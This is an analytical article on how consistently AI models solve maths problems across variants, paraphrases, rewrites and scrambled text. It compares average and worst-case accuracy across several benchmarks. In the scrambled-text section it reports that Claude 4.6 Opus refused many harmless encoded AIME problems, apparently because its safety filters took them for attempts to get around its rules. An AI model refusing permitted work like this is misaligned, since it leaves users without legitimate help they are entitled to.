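Developers often quote a single DynaMath score without saying whether it is the worst-case score. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, label their scores only "DynaMath". But the table in *InternVL3.5* labels its scores as worst case. *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025), about models for mobile devices, and *Insight-V++* (2026) also use worst-case accuracy, as a measure of how reliably a model reasons.

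| Model | DynaMath score | Kind of score | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 60.9% | worst case | *InternVL3.5* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | worst case | *InternVL3.5* |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 37.7% | worst case | *InternVL3.5* |
| OpenMMReasoner (7B) | 34.9% | worst case | *Insight-V++* |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 81.4% | not stated | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 82.0% | not stated | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
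| Qwen3.6 Plus | 88.0% | not stated | LLM Stats |

The unlabelled scores are almost certainly averages, because a worst-case score of 81.4% would put GPT-5 mini 20 points above the larger GPT-5. As averages, all three are higher than the 77.3% that Zou and colleagues' students scored.

Each source gives only one score per model, so the gap between average and worst-case scores can't be calculated directly. If GPT-5's average score is at least as high as GPT-5 mini's, GPT-5's gap is 20 points or more, compared with 29 for GPT-4o.

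The tables don't give the number of variants, but it was probably ten. *Insight-V++* lists GPT-4o at 34.5%, almost the same as the model's original ten-variant score of 34.7%, whereas three variants would have given about 48%.

Small models have improved too. InternVL3-8B scored 25.5% in the worst case, and its successor of the same size scored 37.7%, slightly above GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, doesn't guarantee a score that high. The 7-billion-parameter models that *Insight-V++* lists as trained this way have worst-case scores from 16.5% to 34.9%.

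UGMathBench has no images, so these comparisons leave it out. They offer no newer score to set beside o1-mini's 56.3% over three versions.

### Newer models with both scores

Azmi and colleagues' benchmark, Sci-ρ, provides what the DynaMath reports lack. It has 199 maths seed questions with figures, and the team tested 17 models on ten variants of each. These are some of the maths results:

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Gap in points | Worst-case ÷ average |
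| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 72.4% | 17.9 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 66.3% | 19.9 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 60.3% | 24.8 | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.4% | 33.7% | 37.7 | 47% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.8% | 35.2% | 29.6 | 54% |

The best models' worst-case accuracy is closer to their average accuracy than GPT-4o's was on DynaMath, where its worst-case accuracy was 54% of its average. This comparison is rough because the questions are different. GPT-5.4 failed at least one variant of each of 55 seed questions, but still solved about 65% of those questions' variants.

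Models with similar averages can also differ greatly in consistency. The two Qwen models are 3 points apart on average and 11 points apart in the worst case. Azmi and colleagues suggest that the larger one does worse because it uses only 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time.

The team also inspected 52 seed questions that GPT-5.4 had got wrong, drawn from all five science subjects. Misread figures caused 63.5% of the failures, faulty knowledge or logic 28.8% and calculation errors 7.7%. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.5% of the variants with changed numbers and 37% of those with changed colours, though there were only 100 colour variants.

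One maths question shows a parabola and a line that cuts it at A and B, and asks for the x-coordinate of the point where the tangent is parallel to that line. This is always halfway between the x-coordinates of A and B. In one variant, A was at x = −2.48 and B at x = 1.68, and GPT-5.4 correctly answered −0.4. In another, the answer was 0.01. GPT-5.4 again started with the right method, but then relied on the figure, where the point appears to be near zero, and got the question wrong. The benchmark accepts answers within 1% of the correct one, so a solver who rounds to one decimal place would pass the first variant and fail the second.

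### New numbers without figures

The table gives RV-Bench results for the benchmark's 115 seed questions from MATH, with five variants of each. Hong and colleagues call worst-case accuracy "group accuracy".

| Model | Originals | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Original-to-variant drop | Average-to-worst gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 85.2% | 7.5 | 7.3 |
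| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| o1-mini | 90.4% | 84.0% | 67.8% | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% | 6.8 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.4% | 46.4% | 25.2% | 11.0 | 21.2 |

The gaps for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two reasoning models from January 2025, are at most about half of GPT-4o's. But DeepSeek-R1's score drops about as much as GPT-4o's from the original questions to the variants.

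A few seed questions may account for most of that drop. For seven seed questions, DeepSeek-R1 solved the original but failed at least four of the five variants, which accounts for 28 to 35 of its 43 wrong answers. Hong and colleagues take such failures as a sign that a model hasn't understood the problem. However, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each show the same pattern on seven questions, and o1-mini on six. The count barely changes between models of such different ability, which suggests that some generators produce wrong answer keys or much harder variants. Testing this would require checking whether the models failed on the same questions.

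Models are less consistent on the other half of RV-Bench, which consists of programming exercises rewritten as maths problems. There, o3-mini averaged 77.6% with a worst-case accuracy of 61.7%, and GPT-4o averaged 50.1% with a worst-case accuracy of 20.0%.

### Before and after post-training

The comparisons so far are between finished models, which differ in many ways. In *Beyond Compression*, Li and colleagues studied the effect of post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to answer questions well. They used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME and 40 from the 2023 AMC, an easier American competition. Each problem had three paraphrases, and they counted a paraphrase as solved if any of 16 responses to it was right.

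The team trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on about 45,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They also tested the finished Qwen3-4B that Alibaba released. Alibaba had also trained its model on solutions from larger models, but then had it write its own solutions while a larger model guided its choice of words. Both models started from the same base but were trained separately.

The base model solved all three paraphrases of 26% of the problems, compared with 58% for the team's version and 84% for Alibaba's. DeepSeek-Math-7B, an older model, improved from 5% to 21% with the team's training. DeepSeek's own release, trained with reinforcement learning, reached 20%.

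This measure is much more lenient than worst-case accuracy with one attempt. If a model has the same chance of success on every response, it would pass the two tests this often:

| Chance on each response | All three paraphrases, 16 tries each | All three paraphrases, one try each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 18% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 54% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 92% | 0.8% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 12.5% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 73% |

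The finished Qwen3-4B answered the original questions correctly 68.4% of the time with a single try. Its worst-case accuracy with one try can't be higher than its average accuracy on the paraphrases. If the paraphrases are about as hard as the originals, its worst-case score would be at most about 68% rather than 84%, and the base model's would be at most about 10% rather than 26%.

### Better at paraphrases, or just better?

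Li and colleagues also checked for chance by repeating the test with one wording instead of three. They divided the 48 responses to each original question into three batches of 16 and counted a batch as successful if it contained a right answer. They report the same pattern of improvement for the Qwen models.

Their published success rates allow a closer comparison. Let s be the share of problems solved within 16 responses and u the share solved within 48. On average, the share with a right answer in all three batches of 16 must lie between 3s − 2u and (3s − u)/2. For the Qwen3-4B base model, s is 39% and u is 49%, so the range is 19% to 34%.

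| Model | All three paraphrases | All three batches of the original question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26% | 19–34% |
| Qwen3-4B, the team's training | 58% | 49–63% |
| Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's release | 84% | 81–86% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, base | 5% | 0–7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, the team's training | 21% | 9–29% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, DeepSeek's release | 20% | 5–23% |

In every row, the result for three wordings is within the range for one wording. Qwen3-8B's results are similar, except that the team's version solved all three paraphrases of 65% of the problems, just below its range of 67% to 75%. So new wording seems to have lowered these models' scores little more than chance alone would have. Training made them more consistent mainly by making a right answer more likely on each try, and there is little sign that it specifically taught them to handle paraphrases.

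The Qwen3-4B base model solved every one of the easier AMC problems at least once in 224 attempts, spread across the original, variants and translations of each problem, so post-training could only make correct answers more frequent. On the AIME problems, the base model solved 47% at least once, compared with 77% after the team's training and 90% for Alibaba's release, so these two models also solved problems that the base model had not.

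The DeepSeek results don't rule out that reinforcement learning helps consistency. DeepSeek-Math-7B could write at most 4,096 tokens per response, a quarter of the Qwen models' limit, and it got fewer than 10% of single responses right even after training.

The study also includes three versions of each problem with different numbers. In one AMC problem, two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. They meet 27 miles from the first cyclist's home. Swapping the speeds changes the answer to 18 miles but leaves the method the same.

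### Same numbers, new story

*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 34 models on 130 competition-style problems and four rewritten versions of each. The rewrites change the story and variable names but keep the numbers and the answer. In principle the solution method stays the same, but a memorised answer would also still be correct.

| Model | Originals | Rewritten versions | Change in points |
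| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4% | 63.8% | −11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.4% | 48.9% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.2% | 56.9% | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4% | 72.1% | −3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 96.9% | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 96.4% | +0.2 |

The abstract gives a drop of 9–11% for smaller models, but only the first two models in the table lost that much. Other models of similar size lost 2 or 3 points, and the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, gained 3. Of the 34 models, 28 scored lower on the rewrites. With only 130 originals, a score near 84% has a standard error of about 3 points, so most of the individual drops could be due to chance.

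Some of the rewrites may also be faulty. In one original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs as it would be if Nate handed x of his dogs to Denali. The answer is x = 5. In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob gives y signed copies to Alice. Those copies don't add to Alice's first editions, so the equation becomes

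(16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y),

which gives y = 8. The answer key still says 5.

This matters because the team chose its rewriting style after a trial on a single question, apparently this one. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved it every time when only the variable or the setting changed. In the two fuller rewrites, the two people's goods are of different kinds. o1-mini scored 0% on both, and GPT-4o scored 0% on one and 20% on the other. The models may have been answering the question as written.

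Kirtane and colleagues report only average accuracy, but for the best models this narrows the worst-case score to a small range. GPT-5 gave 16 wrong answers out of 520, on four rewrites each of 130 problems. If every wrong answer was on a different problem, it solved all four rewrites of 114 problems, or 88%. If the wrong answers were all on the same four problems, it solved all four rewrites of 126, or 97%.

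### Scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the text of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some versions reverse the letters of every word, write the text back and forth across a grid, or mix two problems word by word. In nearly all versions, the prompt includes instructions for recovering the original question.

On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Open models did much worse: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, which Golikov and colleagues attribute to refusals. They suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

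Encoding a question doesn't change the method needed to solve it, but a model must decode the question before it can start the mathematics. Gemini scored 99% on AIME 2024 problems written in horizontal lines that alternate in direction, and 65% when the lines ran vertically. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid. These results are better evidence of how models handle unusual text than of whether they have a general method.

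In another experiment, the team left each question unchanged but put unrelated problems before it in the same prompt. All the open models became less accurate on the last problem. Since neither the question nor the method changes, even a benchmark that only repeats its questions could miss this inconsistency.

### What a near-perfect FrontierMath score leaves open

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The technology outlet QbitAI reported the result in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

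This shows that a language model can solve very hard mathematical problems. It is implausible that GPT-6 Astra merely imitates solution steps from its training data, as Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised the models of 2024 did. If it got a question about shrimp or the period of a wave wrong, a slip, a misread figure or a faulty answer key would be a more likely explanation than not knowing the method.

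But the FrontierMath score doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, because it measures success on a list of hard problems rather than on many versions of the same easy one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) tested 53 earlier models and found that performance on complex benchmarks did not translate directly to basic maths. It also found that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models gained no accuracy when their reasoning effort setting went from low to high.

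Outside maths, GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent than GPT-5.2 on the repeated office tasks, but those tasks stayed the same between attempts. Testers could measure its consistency on easier maths by using DynaMath to compare its results across variants of a question with its results across repeats of the same question. This would take about 10,000 answers.
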